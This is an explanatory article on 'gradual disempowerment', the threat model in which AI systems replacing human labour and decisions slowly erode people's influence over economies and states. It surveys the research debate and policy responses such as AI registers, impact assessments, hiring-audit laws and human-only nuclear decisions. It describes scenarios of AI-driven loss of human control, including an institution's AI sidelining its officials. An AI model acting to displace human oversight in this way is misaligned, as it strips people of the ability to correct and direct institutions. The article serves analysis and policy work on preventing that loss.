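# Policies and Institutions for Preserving Human Influence as AI Takes Over Decisions and Work

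## What human influence is and how AI could weaken it

Human influence is the ability of people in general to affect what firms, markets and governments do. Ordinary people have it largely because employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and shops need customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of the work and makes a growing share of the decisions. Delegation means handing a decision or task from a person to an AI system. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. Legislators, unions, economists and AI researchers have proposed laws, taxes, ownership schemes and new institutions to prevent it, and some of these are already in force.

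### The means of influence

Political scientists often define power by what would have happened without it. In 1957, Robert Dahl defined one party's power over another as the extent to which it can change what the other would otherwise do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of how people lose control to an adviser, discusses Dahl's definition alongside two later ideas. Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962 that power also includes preventing options from being considered, and Lukes argued in 1974 that it also includes shaping what people want, in which case they never complain.

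By Dahl's test, a means of influence is anything people can give or withhold that changes what an institution does. Work is the most familiar example. An employer who cannot run a plant without its staff has to pay them and listen when they threaten to leave. Taxes give people similar influence over states, since a government that depends on taxing its people's earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. Military and government service matters most in a crisis, when leaders depend on soldiers and clerks who may refuse to carry out orders.

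People influence what firms sell by choosing what to buy. Voters choose governments and can remove them. Land, savings and shares bring their owners an income, and shares often also give them a say in how a company is run.

People vote, shop and invest more or less on purpose. The influence they have through work, taxes and service is easier to overlook, because they have it even when they aren't trying to influence anything.

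### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on that overlooked part. The six researchers circulated a longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in January 2025 and published this one at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, but that nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot function without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, capable and reasonably willing.

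David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a historical version of the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth.

If AI becomes the cheaper or better option for one task after another, people could lose influence without any single replacement looking like a decision to give it up. A bank automates its loan decisions because its rivals have. A ministry lets a model draft regulations because the drafts arrive sooner. Organizations that refuse fall behind, and each replacement slightly reduces the need for people. A strike costs an employer very little if software can do the strikers' jobs the same day. A government that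 collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to worry about its citizens, and critics have long said the same of states funded by oil. Citizens also cannot appeal to the conscience of automated police and soldiers.

The explicit controls weaken as well. People without wages have less to spend, so firms pay less attention to what they want. Elections continue, but Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians would gradually become conduits for their AI advisers, and that voters would at first be better represented as a result. Later, he said, voters would keep electing candidates who promised human oversight, but competitive pressure would prevent any government from delivering it.

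Some institutions already reward outcomes that people dislike, as when a media company profits from compulsive viewing, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more aggressively than human staff would. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes what people buy and vote for. People ordinarily use one of these systems to correct another, but that stops working when they lose influence over all of them together. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, which they consider an existential catastrophe. Their argument does not require an AI that seeks power or disobeys its operators.

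The seriousness of a loss of human influence depends largely on whether it can be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, defines the end state by two conditions, both of which must hold: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. People may still hold formal authority in that state. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to it, and policymakers can intervene in two places, by preserving people's influence or by preserving the means to restore it. A country that automated its tax office could still be safe if it kept the legal power and enough trained officials to take the work back.

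That reserve of skill may be the first thing lost. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that come to see human judgement as a slow and expensive bottleneck. They stop using it, the experts leave for places where people want their work, and eventually nobody has the knowledge or standing to contest the machines' decisions, although the formal right to do so remains.

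### Losing a share and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of control shrinks, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to live.

Duvenaud's scenario starts with the milder condition and ends with the worse one. For a long time, goods and services get cheaper, and people enjoy their luxury apartments while a machine economy grows around them. The frightening phase comes when that economy has doubled enough times that land or energy runs short. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the rest of society might then see using an acre to support a few families as criminally decadent, since the same resources could run millions of artificial minds that others find more deserving. People who gave up their influence during the good years would have little power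 to keep the land.

A policy can prevent absolute disempowerment without reducing relative disempowerment. For example, a monthly payment from the state keeps people fed, but it gives them no say in what firms or ministries do and makes them depend on whoever sets the payment. Duvenaud also fears its effect on politics, because groups living off a fixed pot of money can gain only at one another's expense, though he grants that the pot could grow.

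### Doubts about the diagnosis

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called Kulveit and colleagues' argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, then asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" The question is fair. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. Kulveit and colleagues do describe present institutions as "fairly aligned" with people, but they add that they do not mean just or fully satisfying. Their argument survives Cowen's objection because it requires only that some alignment exists and that AI could erode it. The objection is a bigger problem for the remedies, most of which have to pass through legislatures and regulators that may already respond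 poorly to the public.

Cowen also objects that AIs are unlikely to collude. A lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against anyone, and Cowen sees no reason why AIs in China and America would. He also expects cheap copies of leading models to spread ownership. On Marginal Revolution, he therefore forecasts "checks and balances forever". This argument relies on competition, but workers can become poor without any collusion if no employer wants to hire them. Cowen's point about dispersed ownership is harder to dismiss, though it depends on who ends up holding the shares.

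The fullest critique, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that although wages may vanish, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earned wages, competition among endlessly copied AIs could drive those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. People with money would still decide what culture gets made by choosing what to consume.

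Duvenaud answered Wiblin with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings likewise lost their power and became figureheads. The example of kings supports the argument only partly, because English kings lost some of their power by force. Parliament's side had Charles I beheaded in 1649, and James II lost the throne to an invasion and fled. A stronger reply is that the value of income from capital depends on the state's willingness to protect it. People who lose their savings can go back to work only if someone still wants their labor. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small rent forever.

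Davidson also doubts that the process could disempower everyone. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and Davidson sees little reason for them to compete until they lose their own influence if their AIs are truthful and do as they are told. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power, even though the technical problem of controlling AI has been solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The other side replies that a government's AI may serve the government as an institution rather than its ministers, who would be left to sign what the AI produces.

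Much of this dispute matters less for policy than it seems to, because the two camps disagree about whether the last few dozen executives and officials would also lose control. Human influence belongs to people in general, so a world in which only those few keep control has already lost nearly all of it. Davidson finds the mechanism much more convincing when most people lose out through markets and cultural change while the owners of AI stay in charge.

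Davidson would put off much of the work, because a slow problem becomes clearer as it develops and better AI will be available to help. Duvenaud wants stronger institutions in place before people lose the power to insist on them. If Sahoo is right that unused skills decay, the harm from waiting grows every year, but neither side has data on how fast skills decay.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these scenarios leave out society. Jedlička objects that their feedback only makes things worse, as if people would not respond to their own displacement with strikes, revolts or new parties. The European Union, China and the United States also have such different institutions that a uniform global slide looks unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt, and Jedlička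 concedes that the direct effects of nineteenth-century machine-breaking were often short-lived. The criticism is still sound, and it gives policy a role, since a law against some kind of delegation to AI is one of the checks that the scenarios omit.

Finally, some delegation is good. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) cites research, going back to Paul Meehl's work in 1954, showing that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. Where it does, keeping the human decision for the sake of influence means worse decisions for patients, borrowers or defendants. Davidson goes further, suggesting that refusing to hand control to well-behaved and more competent AI could be a grave mistake.

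### The debate in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the idea had reached general audiences. In September, the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026) reported that arguments over such scenarios had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* focused on gradual disempowerment and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

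Writers still disagree about the odds. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, a figure that includes faster kinds of AI takeover. Cowen does not expect such a loss. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is no scientific method for determining how likely AI is to kill off humanity, and that people who quote a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, collapse or the loss of control over society. Some sceptics have come to take the risk of a gradual loss more seriously. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover, and worries more about what happens as organisations rebuild human work around AI.

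Gradual disempowerment is a forecast, and nobody has measured it happening to a society. The nearest evidence is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI and connects them to the larger forecast with a conditional argument. If teams of people and AI produce work that drifts from human values, and those teams outcompete people working alone, then more of the work that matters will drift. Sahoo uses a simulation to estimate that human capacity will fall past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, but these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

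### Four kinds of response

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds. The first is measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The second is limiting AI influence through compulsory human oversight, restrictions on what AI may own and taxes on AI revenue. They regard these limits as stopgaps. The third is strengthening human influence through better democratic processes or AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. The fourth, aligning whole systems, is the most ambitious and least developed. It involves working out how an economy or a state could go on serving people it no longer needs.

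The main policies on offer match up with the means of influence roughly as follows.

| Policy | Means of influence it tries to protect | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and impact assessment (a documented study of an automated system's likely effects, usually made before use) | Votes and work, by showing voters and staff where AI decides | Measuring |
| Reserved decisions (decisions that only a human may make) | Service in administrations, courts and armies | Limiting AI influence |
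| Rights to a human decision or to meaningful human review (by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome) | Service in administrations; customers' and citizens' power to object | Limiting AI influence |
| Training and accountability for human decision-makers | Service in administrations | Strengthening human influence |
| Limits on legal personhood for AI (the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property and making contracts) | Ownership | Limiting AI influence |
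| Automation levies (charges on replacing human work, or on AI use itself) and staged approval | Work and taxes | Limiting AI influence |
| Labour agreements on AI | Work | Strengthening human influence |
| Public wealth funds (which hold shares or other assets for all citizens) and wider share ownership | Ownership | Strengthening human influence |
| Competition policy | Purchases, by keeping alternatives available | Strengthening human influence |
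| Public and cooperative AI institutions | Votes and ownership | Strengthening human influence; aligning whole systems |

The influence people have through their purchases gets little direct protection, and a choice of suppliers doesn't help people who have no income. Aligning whole systems is mentioned once, tentatively, because nobody has yet worked out a concrete plan for it.

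## Finding out where AI decides: disclosure and impact assessment

Most of these policies depend on knowing which decisions people have already delegated to AI. A legislature cannot reserve a decision for humans, or tax its automation, if it doesn't know that software now makes it. Governments often don't know this about their own offices. While Canada was planning a public list of its AI systems, Global News reported that an official had admitted the federal government had no "full and complete list" of them.

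A record also shows change that individuals can't see. A claimant whose benefit falls because of an AI model sees one decision, but only a count repeated over years would show how much governments have delegated to AI in total.

Four tools supply parts of such a record. Public registers list the systems an institution uses, which helps legislators, journalists and researchers. Individual notices tell people that AI played a part in a decision about them, and without one they may never think to complain. Impact assessments come earliest, when a system is still easy to change or drop. Reports of job losses due to AI come after workers have been replaced, but they cover work, which the other tools mostly miss.

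### Registers and notices

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Officials assembled it from existing documents, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and the Government of Canada (2025) warns that some entries are incomplete.

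Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The government has over 200 departments and agencies, so roughly four in five are missing from the register, though some may have nothing to list. About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. The entries describe technical abilities and expected savings, but they rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or what happens when an officer disagrees with it. This is the most important gap for judging human influence, because readers learn little from an entry for a tool that flags high-risk travellers unless they also know how often border officers overrule it. Das and colleagues studied the register and did not watch anyone using the systems, so officers may have more freedom than the entries suggest.

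The Government of Canada consulted the public on a better version between January and March 2026, and promised in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* to report on the responses in fall 2026.

New York City has published an annual list for longer, and a city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the latest one included a record number of tools. But city agencies report their own systems, so the increase could reflect more AI, more honest reporting or both.

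Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool to summarise the medical and service records in disability claims. The department tells applicants that it will mention the tool in their decision letter if staff used it on their file. Staff may approve a claim based on the summary, but they must review the whole file before refusing one. A bad summary is therefore more likely to delay a veteran's money than to cause a refusal. Veterans can also get a copy of the summary through an access-to-information request. A public register could add the number of claims staff now approve without reading the full file, which the public can't learn from the letters.

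### How Canada scores a benefits system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires about 97 institutions to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when the system only gives an officer a score or a summary and the officer makes the final decision. An institution therefore can't avoid the rules by having a person sign the result. The directive still has large exclusions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that institutions have not significantly modified.

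The assessment is a questionnaire that the department fills in about its own project. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Earning at least 80 percent of the safeguard points lowers a department's risk score by 15 percent. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

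Employment and Social Development Canada used an older version to assess a model for unemployment benefits. New information about a claimant's past employment can change what the government owes them, which leads to about 300,000 recalculations each year. The model predicts whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and give officers the rest.

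The system scored 30 points in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Eighteen came from questions about data:

- four for using personal information
- two for using it in decisions about the same people
- four for combining several sources
- four for connecting to other computer systems
- four for routine matters such as who collected the data

The other 12 risk points came from the rest of the questionnaire. The department chose "little to no impact" for rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, which scored one point each. It also answered that the stakes were not very high, that people claiming unemployment benefits were not particularly vulnerable, and that the task needed no judgement, which all scored zero. Its 29 safeguard points did not reduce its risk score, but a score of 30 was still low enough for Level I.

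The department acknowledged that, in the worst case, the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant deserves more. It reported that the model identifies no-change claims with 90 percent accuracy. Officers check a random sample by hand and do the full recalculation if a claimant asks about their file. But Level I requires no notice, so a claimant who receives too little may have no reason to ask.

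This table shows the directive's main requirements as of 2024. The number of reviewers comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to clients | Must a human make the final decision? | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little impact) | 0–25% | None | None | No | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | No | None |
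| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published description of the system | Yes | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published description of the system | Yes | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Only Levels III and IV require a human to make the final decision. On the current questionnaire, Level III starts at about 86 points, and the section on impact contributes at most 52. A system with the worst possible answers on rights, health and income would still be at Level II unless it also scored badly on things like data and project management.

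The discount for safeguards can also remove the requirement that a human make the decision. A system with 90 risk points belongs at Level III, but with enough safeguards its score drops to 76.5, which is Level II. Rewarding safeguards makes sense for preventing errors but less sense for preserving human influence, because an audit trail or a privacy review doesn't replace an official who can refuse.

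### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

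A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues say nobody can know how many of the employers without a report, about 95 percent of the total, were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, has never heard of the law or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance",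 meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers had a financial incentive not to publish their audits. Fines ran from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published audit showing discrimination could help someone bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which may be because the tools were fair or because employers with worse numbers kept them private.

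A later state audit went further than the students could. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA reports that state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled to spot violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. The city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

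### Europe's delay and Colorado's revisions

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain high-risk systems go into use. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could cause, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then notify a regulator of the results.

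Most private employers are exempt from this duty, although the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Ljungholm (2026) would extend the duty to all high-risk commercial uses and give regulators enough resources for real technical audits. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, focus on involving the public in the assessments. Their proposal addresses a weakness also found in the Canadian benefits example, where the department consulted no outside groups.

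These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 27 covers. The European Parliament gave the package final approval in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*). Europe therefore has no compulsory assessments to learn from yet, so Article 27 has no track record to support its use as a model for policy.

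Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader in that it covered private decisions about jobs, loans and housing. As passed, it required businesses to assess high-risk systems every year, tell people when AI played a substantial part in a major decision, and explain unfavourable outcomes. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, then reconsidered its provisions. Much of the commentary still describes the 2024 text, so the current statute is a better starting point for anyone borrowing from the law.

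### Reporting AI-related layoffs

An employer can usually tell whether it uses an AI hiring tool, but it may not know whether AI caused a layoff, because a company often buys software, loses a customer and reorganises a department in the same quarter. It also has reasons to give a misleading answer, since blaming AI may impress investors and denying AI's role may avoid a dispute with staff.

In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation and AI to the form that employers file before large layoffs. According to press reports in the following months, no employer had named AI as a cause. This is weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs, because the employers judged the cause themselves.

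A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. It would also cover jobs that employers leave unfilled because of AI, which matters because a firm can shrink for years without dismissing anyone. But the bill relies on employers to decide whether AI was the cause. If employers had to report headcount by occupation and the tasks they moved to AI, officials would have facts they could check, and economists could estimate how much AI contributed to the job losses.

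### Testing a disclosure law

Five years after Canada introduced its directive, Western News (2024) reported that departments had published only 18 assessments. No one can calculate a compliance rate from that count without knowing how many systems the directive covered. Regulators could estimate the number of systems from purchasing records and then publish the share of covered bodies that had filed.

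Letting each organisation decide whether a rule applies to it can undermine even a strict law. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) describes an audit of four New York State agencies, which found agencies largely on their own in regulating AI. One had exempted its facial recognition. California's new rules on automated decisions invite similar disputes because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (Mondaq, *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*). A lawmaker could instead require every organisation above a certain size to file either an assessment or a signed statement of why it is exempt. Regulators could then investigate false statements, which is much easier than investigating organisations that file nothing.

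It is harder to find out whether an assessment has ever stopped a system. Canada's questionnaire has no failing score, and even a system with the maximum score can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. Departments must publish the final results before launch, so the public mostly sees assessments of projects that went ahead. If a draft assessment persuaded a department to abandon a bad project, there may be no public record of it.

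San José, California, was piloting cameras and software that could detect tents and lived-in vehicles as well as potholes. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the city's privacy office worked with researchers on an assessment process that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. To judge whether such a process changes projects, an evaluator would need the first proposal, the objections and the final design, including for projects the city dropped.

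## Choosing which decisions only humans may make

Once a government knows which decisions AI makes, it can reserve some of them for people. Reserving a decision keeps a person able to refuse, but people may decide more slowly or make more mistakes than AI, so lawmakers need a way to choose which decisions are worth reserving.

### Four tests and their conflicts

Legal scholars, philosophers and arms-control campaigners have offered four main reasons for reserving a decision:

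- Nobody can undo it, as with an execution or a missile launch.
- It uses force or takes away someone's liberty.
- Its legitimacy depends on who makes it.
- Someone must answer for it.

Legitimacy is the least obvious of these. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be liable to judgement. A juror could one day be a defendant, but software couldn't. On that view, even a perfectly accurate automated verdict would lack the legitimacy of a fallible jury's. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues from answerability that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons at all if nobody can fairly be blamed when one commits an atrocity.

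The tests often conflict with one another, or with the interests of the people they are meant to protect. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrest records and estimated that using its predictions to decide bail could cut pre-trial jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. If that is even roughly right, a rule that reserves bail decisions for judges because liberty is at stake keeps many people in jail. Defendants may still want to give a judge information the model lacks. That is a reason to hold a hearing, where the judge could also use the model's prediction.

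Missile defence is an even harder case. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Firing is an irreversible use of force, but the deaths would also be irreversible if a missile sank the ship. Answerability doesn't always require a human decision. A law could make a company pay for any harm its AI causes, so victims would be compensated even if nobody at the company had decided anything. Sparrow's argument withstands this objection only because it concerns blame for killing, which money doesn't settle.

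If a legislature reserved for humans every decision that met any one of the four tests, it would have to reserve parking fines. If it required all four, it would reserve little more than nuclear launches and the most serious criminal sentences. Tax rates meet some of the tests but not all, since the legislature can change them the next year but few voters would accept an AI setting them.

All four tests also judge decisions one at a time. The Canadian model that closes unemployment recalculations makes small decisions that an officer can correct, so most of the tests would allow it. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of decisions like these. Reserving a few grave decisions for humans can keep people in critical positions, but it does little about the millions of minor decisions that together determine how an institution treats the public.

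### A model from government contracting

For decades, American law has limited what government work private contractors may do, a problem similar to limiting what AI may decide. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes committing the United States to a contract, directing military action and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. It excludes gathering information and giving advice.

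A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office explains how to apply the definition. Contractors can't perform acts that are governmental by nature, such as arresting a person or sentencing someone to prison, however little judgement those acts involve. For other work, the test is how much discretion the contractor would have, and officials must keep any work that requires making choices existing rules don't settle.

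The letter also describes work "closely associated" with these functions, such as helping to draft regulations or evaluate bids. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must supervise them more closely and keep enough skilled staff of its own to stay in control. A contractor can also end up performing a reserved function without formally deciding anything, if its work is so extensive or so close to a finished product that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgement.

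Suppose an immigration agency applied these rules to AI. Refusing asylum affects a person's liberty, so an officer would have to do it. Waiving a fee for everyone below a fixed income involves no discretion, so software could do it. Drafting the reasons for a refusal is closely associated with the decision, so AI could do it under supervision. But if the software sent officers a complete refusal letter and they had only five minutes to read the file, the draft would pre-empt their judgement, and the agency would have delegated the refusal itself.

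Contracting also shows how the doctrine can fail. In 2002, the US Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to manage Deepwater, a project to modernise its fleet. The contractors had so much control that the Coast Guard struggled to oversee the programme. It took back the lead role in 2007, after hulls buckled on patrol boats that the project had lengthened. An agency that delegates too much to AI might find the work harder to take back, especially if its experts have left.

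The doctrine would need changes before it could apply to AI, because it was written to separate public employees from private ones, and an agency that runs its own software hasn't hired a contractor. Congress would need to require the employee to exercise the judgement as well as hold the post.

### What existing rules reserve

The reservations already in place are narrower than their publicity suggests. What matters is the exact act that each one keeps for a human.

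| Rule | Act reserved for a human | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| France's data law of 1978, as amended | Assessing a person's behaviour in a court decision, without relying on an automated evaluation of their personality | Legal research, drafting and other work that doesn't profile the person |
| Opinion of China's Supreme People's Court, 2022 | Deciding a case | Give judges results for reference |
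| California's SB 1120, 2024 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Sort requests and make recommendations |
| Illinois's therapy law, 2025 | Making therapeutic decisions and communicating with clients as a therapist | Office work, and treatment plans that a licensed professional reviews and approves |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning and advice |
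| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | Taking the actions that carry out a president's nuclear order | Other work that doesn't compromise nuclear safeguards |

The French law originally barred courts from basing any decision that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile, even in part. Administrative and private decisions could draw on a profile as long as it was not the only basis. Many newer laws lack this distinction. Legislators in 1978 evidently thought a profile could sway a judge even as one factor among several. France has since reworded the law but kept the stricter rule for courts.

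China's Supreme People's Court took the opposite approach. In an opinion, it encouraged judges to use AI, but said that AI may not replace them however advanced the technology becomes, and that they remain responsible for their rulings. In practice, judges with heavy caseloads may find the AI's advice hard to ignore because agreeing can save time. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation.

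California's law covers insurers that use software to judge whether patients need the care their doctors request. A licensed physician or another competent clinician must decide, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law bars software from denying, delaying or changing care but doesn't mention approvals. Similarly, the Canadian rule lets staff approve a veteran's claim from an AI summary but not refuse it. This asymmetry makes sense for protecting patients but is less useful for preserving human influence. The insurer could still automate most of its decisions, and the clinicians who make the rest work for the insurer.

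Illinois went further by prohibiting AI from conducting therapy, even under a therapist's supervision. Licensed professionals also may not use AI to detect clients' emotions. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material.

### Nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to the White House statement in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The official Chinese summary made the same point. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* recounts that a month earlier, the Biden administration had prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, while China had resisted making any public declaration.

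Neither the United States nor China gave up much by agreeing not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that nobody had feared an imminent handover to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). A year earlier, Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute had called such an agreement "pretty low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). The agreement still took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

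The Lima statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. If a president launched because an AI warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles, the launch would still count as under human control in the Lima sense. The American nuclear policy of October 2022 was broader, since it promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Human judgment in informing decisions mattered a great deal in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Petrov had no authority to launch, so a rule that reserved only the launch decision for humans would not have required a human in his role.

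Congress put part of the principle into law in December 2024. The defence authorisation act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The policy has no penalty attached. A 2023 bill would have been stronger because it barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Military programmes need money every year, so a spending ban gives Congress a way to enforce the rule.

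### Autonomous weapons and the Trump–Xi talks

Conventional weapons are harder to agree on because armies already want autonomy in them. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's 128 states decide by consensus, so American and Russian opposition was enough to prevent formal treaty negotiations.

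The mandate lost much of its strength in the final weeks. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiating a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol is a treaty text, but the "instrument" that delegates eventually approved could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Seven countries had wanted to finish a draft in 2027. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

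Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote those laws before machines could choose targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, which is fair after more than ten years of talks. But the result does not yet require any country to reserve any decision for humans.

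Two days before the Geneva decision, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without a human. These are different rules, since a drone that chose one target on its own in an ongoing battle would break the first but probably comply with the third.

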